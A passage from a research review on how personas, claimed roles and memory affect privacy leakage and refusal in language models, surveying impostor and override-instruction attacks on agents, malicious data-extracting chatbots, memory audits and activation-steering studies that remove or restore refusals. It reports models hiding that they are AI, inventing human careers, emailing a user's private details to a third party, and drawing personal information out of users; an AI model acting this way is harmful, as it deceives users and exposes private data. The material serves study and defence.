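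For this comparison, the researchers gave the proprietary models a different system prompt, which allowed them to use private information for their tasks but never to share it when asked. The open models had no such rule. Moon and colleagues attribute the larger improvement in proprietary models to stronger training to follow system instructions, but the rule itself may have caused it. Giving both groups the same system prompt would help separate these explanations.

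The result suggests that an obvious attempt to remove a model's restrictions can backfire when the model has a clear rule to follow. It is weak evidence about subtler roles, because TRAP's persona was one sentence long, appeared in the same message as the question and claimed to have no restrictions. A role developed over ten turns of a story about a school office would be a much less obvious attempt.

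A newer test casts doubt on whether models reliably recognise even obvious attacks. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) had an impostor contact an AI agent that could make payments and open its user's password manager. The impostor, played by GPT-5.4, might pose as a relative and gradually ask for more. In one version it used only persuasion, and in another its messages also contained direct instructions to override the agent's safety rules.

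| Agent | Attack success, persuasion alone | Attack success, with override instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |

With the override instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell by more than half, possibly because the instructions acted as a warning, while the rates for GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 rose. The figures cover 160 tasks in Chinese and combine unauthorised payments with leaked credentials, so they do not show how often the agents gave away private information. The tests also included no matching request without the impostor's false identity, so the effect of the persona cannot be calculated.

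### What a claimed job changed

Moon and colleagues also tested claimed roles, using the 250 corporate documents in TRAP. They added a sentence describing the user either as a manager with full access to the documents (for example, the head of human resources for personnel files) or as a general employee with no access. The table shows the result for the authorised user minus the result for the unauthorised user, in percentage points.

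| Model | Task accuracy | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +30.0 | −26.4 |
| GPT-5 | −2.8 | −18.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +2.8 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.6 | −0.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the private value for 66 more of the 250 documents when the user was supposedly authorised, and GPT-5 gave it for 47 more. The privacy scores of the other four models changed by less than 1 point.

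Moon and colleagues call this a systematic vulnerability, because anyone can claim to be a manager. But their comparison doesn't quite show that the claim made the model reveal the information, because they never tested the same prompts with no statement about the user. Suppose a model leaks 50% of the values when the prompt doesn't describe the user, 50% to a manager, and 24% to an employee who has no access. The 26-point difference would come entirely from the model withholding more from the employee, and an impostor would gain nothing by claiming to be a manager.

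Claude Sonnet 4.5's task accuracy supports this possibility. The researchers say that task accuracy barely changed in any model, but Sonnet's was 30 points higher for the authorised user. The same pattern appears in every document format; with images, its task accuracy was 42 points higher and its privacy score 36 points lower. Sonnet may have declined both to do tasks and to answer questions for someone the prompt described as lacking access, which a company that had verified its users would probably want.

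GPT-5, by contrast, completed the tasks about equally often for both users but revealed the document's contents less often to the unauthorised one. This too could be a sensible response to the information it had.

Moon and colleagues want both users to get the same answer, because the model cannot verify the claim. TRAP put the claim in the user's message, where an impostor could write the same sentence as an honest manager. A claim that came from the company's login system would deserve more weight, but the experiment did not vary the source.

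### Impostors, developers and forged consent

On the two easier of the four difficulty levels, the agents tested by He and colleagues could check the impostor's story by contacting the user's family, who would truthfully deny it. The agents seldom did. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, but it verified only about 32% of the claims it could have checked and was still among the easiest to deceive. GPT-6 verified about 14% and had the lowest attack success rate, so it must have resisted most attacks by other means.

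A model can also accept a false claim without disclosing anything. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five chatbots that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. When the user asked for a test to prove it, Claude refused to write one, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers couldn't prove anyone's identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, marked the answers and declared that the user was a developer.

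The false identity gave the user no extra access in the checks that followed. Llama claimed it could access its own hidden settings, but some of the details it gave did not match the computer it was running on. It still refused requests for passwords and server details. Qwen and Mistral answered that the user's new status gave no extra access. This is weaker evidence because Abbas and Xu only asked these two models what they would do and did not make the forbidden requests. The study also covered only technical secrets, not private information about other people.

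Attackers can also deceive a model without claiming a job. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), simulated attackers posed as the person whose information they wanted, or forged a message giving that person's consent. A forged message doesn't change the recipient, but it gives the model a false transmission principle. Consent would normally make the disclosure appropriate, so a model that weighs all five elements of contextual integrity could reason correctly and still give Calder's address to the wrong person. Under the study's proposed defence, the agent waits for a reply from the person's own authenticated account.

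### Characters who know too much

In the experiments so far, someone asks for a private fact and the model can refuse. Role-play creates a different problem when the model has information that its character shouldn't have. A model playing a secretary might, without being asked, mention a letter that only the head teacher has read.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in 480 short scenes. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a bystander who doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model's input contains the Spanish sentence and a record of the languages the character knows.

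A character might mention a warehouse by chance, so each scene has a twin that is identical except for the hidden fact. Zhang takes the share of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact and subtracts the share that mention the twin's. If 80% of replies mentioned the scene's own fact and 5% mentioned the twin's, the "net use" of the hidden fact would be 75 percentage points.

Across 11 open models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked out of character, ten of the 11 correctly answered that the character couldn't understand the foreign speech in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was still 68 points. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed a similar gap between their answers and their behavior on PrivacyLens.

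The characters also revealed private messages they could not have read, with a net use of 72 points. This is the closest the study comes to privacy, though the secrets were about objects and hiding places. It tests whether a model can keep information separate within a story, but not whether it refuses requests for real people's details.

Zhang ran part of the test on newer and larger models. The last column of the table gives results for two versions of the scene, the first in a format that most of these models handled well and the second with a different system prompt, character description, data layout and question. All figures are percentage points of net use.

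| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech | Inaudible speech, before and after the format change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 at most in either format |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 → 67.2 |

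Most of the proprietary models played the character without using information it was not entitled to. When the character was entitled to the information, they used it in about 99% of replies, so they were not just saying less overall. This is good evidence that a model can follow an instruction to play a role and still keep a secret.

For some models, however, success depended on details that should not matter. Gemma-4-31B never used the inaudible speech in one format, but when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, the model's net use rose to 62 points, and to 96 points in a second set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B was more sensitive to the character description, which raised its net use from 9 to 68 points. Testing in a single format could have made either model look very good or very bad.

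Zhang came close to isolating the effect of playing the character by asking the open models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. Net use fell from 82 to 76 points for the unknown language and from 87 to 81 for inaudible speech, so speaking as the character accounted for only about 6 points. Most of the problem was that the models used everything in the scene, whoever was supposed to be speaking. When Zhang replaced each hidden event with only what the character could have noticed, net use fell to zero.

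More reasoning helped some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use for the unknown language fell from 26 to 3 points when it reasoned longer, but switching reasoning on made little difference in most of the open models. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of agents that hold users' stored memories, found that reasoning models leaked more than otherwise similar models without reasoning. Developers would have to test the effect of reasoning on each model.

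### Professional personas and honesty about being an AI

A persona can also suppress good behaviour unrelated to privacy, such as a model disclosing that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open models how they had acquired their knowledge and expertise. With no persona, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% of responses. When the system prompt made them a financial adviser, a small business owner, a classical musician or a neurosurgeon, the average rate fell to 36.2%. Some models playing the neurosurgeon claimed years of medical school and thousands of operations.

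In a separate experiment, Diep tried different instructions with the neurosurgeon persona. A higher figure is better here because the information is about the model itself and the user has good reason to want it.

| Instructions | Responses that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon persona only | 22.7% |
| With a general instruction to prioritise honesty | 26.2% |
| With permission to be honest about its true nature if asked | 66.6% |
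| With the persona described as role-play | 12.4% |

The models could therefore acknowledge being an AI while playing a surgeon, so inability doesn't explain the low rate. A specific instruction worked much better than a general one, though its effect ranged from an 8-point fall in one model to an 89.5-point rise in another. No one asked the model directly whether it was an AI, so failing to mention it wasn't always a lie. But describing a surgical career is hard to excuse in an assistant that offers factual advice.

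In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, did ask models directly whether they were AI. The models usually said they were under ordinary instructions, but did so much less often during role-play. The researchers warn that users who don't realise they are talking to a machine may share sensitive information, which connects this kind of dishonesty indirectly to privacy.

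Neither study measured whether a persona makes a model reveal someone else's information, so the results shouldn't count as privacy leaks. They do suggest testing whether a school that gives its assistant a secretary persona would do better with an explicit rule about staff addresses than with a general instruction to be careful. The two kinds of instruction could work differently for privacy, because a rule against giving out addresses may also block people who are entitled to them.

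### Why the results differ

These studies don't establish that developers have fixed the weakness that Li and colleagues found in 2023. Prompts that promise a model freedom from its rules are now well known, so developers have had years to train against them, and TRAP's proprietary models became more cautious when given one. But override instructions made GPT-6 much easier to exploit in the tests by He and colleagues. Because the studies used different data, tasks and measures, researchers would need to give old and new models the same requests to find out how much newer ones have improved.

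The kind of data matters at least as much. A persona can make a model more willing to answer, but the model can't reveal an address it doesn't recall. Recall isn't an obstacle when the data is in the context. The models in TRAP mostly answered without any role, and Zhang's open models revealed the hidden facts whether they wrote as the character or as its author. In such cases, the leakage rate can be very high even if the persona has little effect.

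Helpfulness may be a better explanation for some of these leaks. In *Loose Lips*, models leaked more of their users' stored information when they prioritized completing the task. Leakage also increased over longer conversations. TRAP uses a single question, so it would miss a model that refuses at first but reveals the information several turns later.

The remaining differences come from the persona itself. An unrestricted persona asks the model to abandon its rules, and a well-trained model can learn to notice that. A claimed role gives the model a reason why the rules might allow an answer, and the reason is sometimes true. The neurosurgeon and the bystander who knows no Spanish do neither, yet while playing these parts the models neglected a fact about themselves or a limit on what the character knew.

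The school secretary in Calder's case combines features of all three. The character has an ordinary job, the job implies access to staff records, and the user may be counting on the story to get past a refusal. The 2023 result and TRAP's apparently reassuring one are poor guides to this case because their personas were so blatant. The experiments with ordinary characters are more relevant, but they tested honesty and invented secrets, so a mistake could not expose anyone's address.

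## Trials with people and audits of deployed assistants

In the prompting experiments, researchers wrote all the requests. Real users may lie to a chatbot, get annoyed with it or tell it more than they meant to. The products they use also often add stored memories, web search and email to the model.

### A trial with 502 people

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company could use a chatbot to draw personal details out of its users. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbots had default instructions. The direct ones asked for personal details at every turn. The user-benefit ones answered the user's question before asking for details. The reciprocal ones also sympathised, told short stories about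 other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

An information-extraction model counted the personal details in each conversation, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 60. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned health conditions and income.

| Chatbot | Details collected | Conversations in which users showed discomfort | Users caught giving false details |
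|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than ordinary | None | 4 |

The last column covers 40 people whose false answers the researchers confirmed, mostly by comparing them with the recruitment platform's records.

Participants thought the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much and posed a greater privacy risk. One said it felt like an interrogation. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and found its questions similarly relevant and justified.

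Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, even though it collected fewer details than the other two. They argue that people answered it more truthfully and noticed less risk. That is plausible, but the counts include false details, so the trial does not show which chatbot collected the most *true* information.

Much of the gap between the ordinary chatbot and the other three probably arose because the others asked for personal details. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for them in about 85% of its conversations, while the other three asked about equally often. Comparing those three is therefore a better test of the effect of manner. Among them, a warm manner made people more comfortable and more honest but did not increase the total amount they disclosed.

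The claim that such chatbots collect "up to 12.5 times" more personal information comes from a King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025). The press release gives no basis for the figure. The paper does not include it, and plots the amounts disclosed without giving averages. A ratio is also a poor summary when the ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing. If a malicious chatbot collected 5 details per conversation, that would be 12.5 times as many as an ordinary chatbot averaging 0.4, but only 6.25 times as many as one averaging 0.8.

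Zhan and colleagues offered 50 new participants an optional form, supposedly to personalise a chatbot, and 24% provided any information. With the largest model, 97.5% of people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 93% to the reciprocal one. The researchers chose these two groups because they had disclosed the most, so the comparison somewhat overstates the difference between chatbots and a form.

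### The role behind the questions

All three models declined when Zhan and colleagues directly instructed them to ask users for personal information, but they complied once the researchers assigned them a role. The Mistral model, the smallest, often stopped asking after two or three exchanges and went back to simply answering questions.

The role helped make the experiment possible, but the trial did not measure its effect. Every malicious chatbot had both a role and instructions to collect information, and the ordinary chatbot had neither. A group with the role but no instructions to collect information would have helped separate the two effects. The paper also does not report how often each model refused without the role.

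Unlike in the Calder case, the company's persona here makes the assistant act against its own user, and no third party's data need be involved. Suppose Calder confides in a companion app that promises to keep her secrets but passes them to the company that owns it. She is both the sender and the subject of the information, and the promise misleads her about the terms on which she is sharing it.

Refusal training helps little here because the improper request comes from the company. The persona effect does not apply either, because the model itself discloses nothing. The equivalent measure would be the number of details users reveal to a chatbot with the persona minus the number they reveal to the same chatbot without it.

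Other people can still be exposed. One participant, talking about family relationships, gave the chatbot siblings' names, addresses and occupations.

Each participant in this trial had only one conversation. In a week-long trial reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), a study of romance scams, people trusted an AI agent more than they trusted human operators, and complied with 46% of its requests compared with 18% of the operators' requests. The study measured compliance rather than disclosure of personal details, but it suggests that a short conversation may understate what a persuasive chatbot can obtain.

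### What commercial assistants remember

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two account holders, whom they call "personas", with 83 personal details each, including health conditions, debts and family events. They chose unusual values where possible, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess.

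The researchers gave the assistants these details in two ways. In some sessions, the user mentioned them in ordinary conversation while getting help with a task. In others, the user pasted in a document or email that contained the details and phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. The audit covered about 3,800 sessions.

They then asked for each detail directly and through three kinds of adversarial request: a task that required the detail, an urgent sentence to complete, and a scenario in which the user claimed to be entitled to it. They repeated the questions after deleting the chat history, and again at least 48 hours after deleting all the memory they could.

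The table gives the results after ordinary conversations. The three middle columns are for accounts with the chat history deleted but the stored memory intact.

| Assistant | Details stored | Disclosed when asked directly | Disclosed to adversarial requests | Disclosed when asked directly after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 35.0% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
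| Copilot | 39.8% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Replika | about 59% | about 26% | about 24% | 13.4% |

The approximate figures for Replika are derived from the averages for all five assistants. A detail counts as stored if it appeared even once, either on the assistant's memory page or in an answer to a direct question. The disclosure columns give the share of all responses that contained the detail, so their figures are much lower.

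Adversarial requests succeeded less often than direct questions. With all memory switched on, direct questions succeeded 27.5% of the time on average, compared with 12.2% for the scenarios with claims of entitlement. Moon and colleagues found the same pattern when they added obvious attack language to questions about documents. But no single kind of request revealed all the information. Copilot, for example, gave an account holder's age only when a task called for it.

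Jarin and colleagues count all these answers as leakage. This is too broad, because an assistant that tells account holders their own blood type has usually done nothing wrong. It is more concerning that the assistants kept sensitive details nobody had asked them to keep, did not show users everything they had kept, and sometimes still produced the details after deletion.

After ordinary conversations, direct questions recovered an average of about 42% of the 83 details, while the assistants' memory pages showed about 21%. Users who checked the page would therefore have seen about half of what they could get by asking. Gemini's and Copilot's memory pages showed none of the details. The paper's statement that memory pages reveal around 20% less than the assistants store refers to percentage points.

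The pasted text made most of the assistants store more. Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude stored no identifiers (such as phone numbers and legal names) after ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them when the text contained cues to remember.

The deletion results are worrying but uneven. After full deletion, ChatGPT still mentioned one account holder's ulcerative colitis and a work visa approval, which would be hard to guess. Other details, such as gender or relationship status, are easier to guess, and the researchers don't report asking the same questions of new accounts that had never received the information. Copilot's disclosure rate after deletion was 23.8% for accounts trained through ordinary conversations but 1.9% for those trained with pasted text. The study used only two invented people, so this difference may be partly due to chance.

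In the clearest breach, Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and got it to write to a third party. The emails contained 31.9% of the details they tried to obtain, although nobody had mentioned those details in that conversation. Gemini sent 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address and an account of a miscarriage. The other assistants did not send emails on their own in these tests, so these results cover only Gemini.

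### Simulated users and a growing record

The audit began with accounts that already held private details. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied how such details accumulate. In their main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 simulated all 300 users, with characteristics taken from US census survey records, and each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant.

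After every conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to the record. In one condition, the assistant could read the earlier summaries while it talked, and in the other it could not. At intervals, the model used the full record to infer 24 facts about the user, such as age, occupation and income. Both conditions kept a record, so any difference between them came from how the assistant's memory affected the conversations.

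By the end, the model could correctly infer an average of 59.3% of the facts with memory and 53.3% without it, weighted to reduce double counting of related facts. Most of the exposure therefore did not depend on memory, but the gap generally widened as the conversations continued.

In one example of how the gap arises, a user mentions changing shifts, and the summary records it. In a later conversation, the assistant gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds a new detail, which goes into the next summary.

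Kaneko and colleagues tested this by removing the assistant's mentions of some facts for ten conversations. Users disclosed 37 of every 1,000 such facts outright for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 where the mentions remained. The drop was 2.3 times as large as predicted from the effect on users' immediate replies, which suggests that each mention also led to later mentions. Refusing to discuss a subject gave users little protection. Simulated users who had been told not to state their characteristics refused more often if they lacked health insurance, and after a refusal the model became more likely to guess that they were uninsured.

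A simulated user may be too cooperative. Many people in the trial by Zhan and colleagues gave false answers when a chatbot asked too many questions, whereas the simulated users mostly confirmed correct facts. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who each discussed matters from their own lives in 30 conversations. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight personal facts. The model first inferred 31 facts correctly during periods with memory and 7 during periods without it, and the count was higher with memory for all eight people. This is good evidence that the effect isn't confined to simulations, though eight people are too few to estimate its size.

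The researchers did not vary the personas of these assistants. The reciprocal chatbots in the earlier trial encouraged disclosure with sympathy and other people's stories, but here a neutral assistant did so by repeating what users had already told it. A warm persona with a long memory might do both, but neither study tested that combination.

### Private phone numbers given to strangers

*Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (Radar Digital, November 2026) reports that the two chatbots gave a Spanish engineer's number to people trying to reach pharmacies and shops. He received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review (in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, June 2026), covers a similar case, in which a Reddit user described about a month of calls from strangers looking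 for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's AI had reportedly misdirected the callers.

Neither case is known to have involved a persona. The callers were trying to reach a business, so an assistant trained to refuse requests for private numbers would have had no reason to refuse them. Most laboratory tests of privacy would miss this failure because they begin with a request for private information. A test that scored only correctness might mark the number given for the pharmacy as wrong without recording that it belonged to a person.

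Such reports can't show how common these disclosures are. The victims in these cases could trace the problem because callers could tell them where they had found the number. If someone used an assistant to find Ruth Calder's address and then wrote to her, she would probably never learn how they got it.

### Why field evidence rarely isolates a persona

After ordinary conversations, with all memory switched on, the companion app Replika withheld information in 45.5% of its responses, compared with between 71.8% and 86.5% for the other four assistants in the audit. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from Replika's friendly character, because it also differs from the others in its model, memory system and safety training. After the pasted-text conversations, Replika had the same companion persona but withheld information more often than ChatGPT or Copilot did.

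Companies also change their products without notice. Meta AI and Perplexity both dropped long-term memory while Jarin and colleagues were preparing their audit, so the researchers had to leave both products out. Differences in an assistant's behavior before and after it was given a new persona could easily reflect a change of model or memory as well.

A company could isolate the persona's effect by randomly assigning users a version with or without it, while keeping the model, memory and tools the same. It could add records of invented people to both versions and have testers make identical requests for them. For a school's assistant, one record could be a fictional teacher's private address, so no real person would be exposed if the assistant disclosed it in its secretary persona.

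## Studies of model internals: why a role can outweigh a refusal

A well-controlled trial of a deployed assistant can show how much a persona changes its answers, but not why. When a model's weights are public, researchers can investigate why by measuring the network's internal activity as it processes a role-play prompt, changing that activity, and checking whether the refusal comes back.

### Three explanations

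Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If the prompt tells the model to stay in character, refusing can mean disobeying that instruction. On this account, the network still produces an internal signal to refuse, but its tendency to follow the instruction is stronger. If so, strengthening the refusal signal should restore refusals, and some instructions should weaken refusals even without a character.

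Wei and colleagues confirmed the last point with 32 harmful requests. When they told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, it answered 7 of them harmfully, compared with 2 when they told it to begin with a neutral greeting. It gave 8 harmful answers when they banned the usual wording of a refusal, and none when they reversed those rules.

Their second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its refusal training did not cover. Their main example is a request in an encoded form that GPT-4 could read and sometimes answered. For personas, this would mean that refusal training included too few role-plays. If so, the network should treat a harmful request made in a story much like a harmless one, and adding more role-play examples to training should solve the problem.

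Results from Claude v1.3 partly support this. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-plays, so it seems to have learned to refuse that type of prompt regardless of the request it contained.

The third explanation is that a role changes which character the model simulates. Text is easier to predict if you know who is speaking, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. According to the Persona Selection Model, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) credits to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many people and characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.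 On this account, refusing is part of the Assistant's character, but a model playing a school secretary predicts what the secretary would say, and secretaries do give out addresses. If this is right, the choice of character should strongly affect whether the model refuses, and pushing the network back towards the Assistant should restore its refusals.

### Activation directions and steering

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. To find a direction in that space for some behaviour, they usually subtract one average activation from another, as Goel and colleagues did for their "privacy direction".

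Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the average is (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the refusal direction is r = (2, 0). If adding a role-play to the harmful requests moves their average to (2, 4), the persona direction is p = (−1, 3). The cosine measures how far the two directions agree:

cos(r, p) = (r · p) ÷ (|r| × |p|) = (2 × (−1) + 0 × 3) ÷ (2 × √10) ≈ −0.32

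Here the role shifts the model partly against refusal, but mostly in a direction unrelated to it. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of −0.32 would mean that the role and refusal directions are partly opposed, by more than chance would explain.

Steering means changing the activation, h, while the model is running. Researchers can add a multiple of a direction v, or remove whatever part of the activation lies along it:

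adding: h → h + αv

removing: h → h − (h · v̂)v̂

The number α sets the strength, and v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1. In the example, adding half of r to the role-play average (2, 4) gives (3, 4), which restores the first number but leaves the role's effect on the second. Removing the persona direction from (2, 4) gives (3, 1), the original average. Real networks are more complicated because a role can change an activation along many directions at once.

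### Harm recognised, refusal lost

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for the point at which a refusal disappears. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and presented both plainly and inside four role-play prompts. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives a contrast, which they measured over the words of the request and again just before the answer begins. They then calculated how much of the plain contrast, r, survived in the role-play contrast, δ:

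score = (δ · r) ÷ (r · r)

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along the original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along that direction. When role-play defeated a refusal, the contrast stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the answer. Reversing selected internal changes restored refusal, so these changes helped cause the harmful answers.

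The networks therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on the answer. This is evidence against the simplest form of mismatched generalisation, in which the story keeps the model from recognising the harm. A subtler form is still possible, in which refusal training may have linked harm to refusal only in ordinary conversations.

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect by itself could have a large one when the others were present. The persona's effect therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, which makes results like the 2023 ones for ChatGPT, where a character came with permission to break the rules, even harder to interpret.

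*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction raised compliance with borderline requests from 75% to 100% in OLMo, from 90% to 100% in Qwen and from 70% to 95% in Llama. In OLMo, the differences between personas almost vanished. A model that complies with everything leaves no room for personas to differ, so this result is consistent with personas working by weakening refusal but doesn't establish it.

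### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona

If a role outweighed the refusal, strengthening the refusal should be enough to overcome the role. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested this in several kinds of network. Most chatbots are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different words. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV-6, a recurrent model, instead carry forward a running summary of the text.

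They calculated a persona direction from what a role-play prompt added to harmful requests, and compared it with the refusal direction. The cosine was −0.30 in two Falcon Mamba models and −0.49 in RWKV-6. In two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it was between +0.52 and +0.76 in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' contributions so far. But in the output of a single layer's attention, before it is added to that total, the cosine was between −0.11 and +0.17. They had measured the Falcon Mamba and RWKV-6 models at a similar point, so the difference in sign comes at least partly from where they measured.

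The positive cosines are odd because they mean role-play moved Mistral's running total *towards* refusal, yet Mistral answered most of the harmful requests. We evidently can't predict from the cosine alone whether a model will refuse.

The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests answered unsafely) under each intervention. The Mistral column shows results for a stronger persona attack.

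| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Strengthening refusal at several layers of Falcon-Mamba lowered the persona attack's success rate further, to 30.0%. The same method cut an attack that used no persona from 98.0% to 5.0%, so personas were unusually resistant. With refusal strengthened, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but some then gave the harmful content anyway. Bosco and Srinivasan think this happens because the role is still in the prompt and pulls the answer back into character as the model writes. In Mistral, strengthening refusal instead raised the success rate of the ordinary role-play attack from 63.5% to 78.0%.

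Suppressing the persona alone hardly helped either. In the two-number example, the same step restored the original activation completely, so the real role-play prompts must have done more than add one direction.

Removing the persona direction while adding the refusal direction worked in Mistral only with directions taken from the attention output, where the two are nearly at right angles. In the residual stream, where they point largely the same way, removing the persona also cancelled the added refusal, and the attack succeeded every time. Against the ordinary role-play attack on Mistral, the combined method only lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it failed in RWKV-6 and in Zamba2, a hybrid of the two designs. The 5.0% result comes from a single run.

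Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a persona direction to models with no role-play in the prompt. When they extracted a "compliant" direction and added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was only −0.18, so the persona direction was not simply the reverse of the refusal direction. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona stops the model from expressing it.

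The recovery at layer 20 is weak evidence for this, because it mostly undoes what the researchers had done at the same layer. Removing the direction at layer 18 inevitably failed because they did not add the persona until layer 20. The results at later layers are more informative. Removing the direction restored refusals to 85.9% at layer 22 and 49.8% at layer 24, so much of the persona's influence still lay along that direction. Adding the refusal direction restored refusals to 42.8% at layer 22 but did almost nothing at layer 14.

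Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. About 56% of the steered Llama's outputs were incoherent, and 42% got past the refusal. "Compliant" is also close to an instruction to answer everything, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a character with an ordinary job.

### The model's picture of the user

A claimed role changes who seems to be asking, and this can also affect whether a model refuses. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues tested this effect in *Who's asking?* (2024), giving Llama 2 13B 100 requests that another model had rewritten to look less obviously harmful. Llama answered, or started to answer, 39% of them.

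Most unflattering descriptions of the user, such as selfish or unlawful, made the model answer less often, but among the flattering ones only curiosity clearly made it answer more. The researchers suspect that the model gave less weight to what users said about themselves when it was flattering. Steering does not rely on such descriptions. Subtracting a "selfish user" direction at layer 13 raised the response rate to 52%, while the best attempt to steer refusal directly raised it only to about 42%.

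The study used 100 requests, so that gap is ten answers, and the researchers had picked the layer where steering worked best. Their human raters also agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful. The study is more useful for what it suggests about the mechanism. Using a technique that puts internal representations into words, the researchers found signs that some user personas led the model to read dangerous requests more charitably. None of the three explanations quite covers this, because the model's view of the request changed while the speaker stayed the same.

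Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that a user's attributes should not affect whether a model answers a dangerous request. Privacy requests are different because the right answer often depends on who would receive the information. But an impression that the user is unselfish doesn't establish who the recipient is.

### The default character and drift away from it

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors applied the same subtraction to character traits. For a trait such as "evil", a model answers questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. Researchers discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instructions, then subtract one group's average activation from the other's. They can use the vector to steer the model, watch for changes during fine-tuning, or filter training data.

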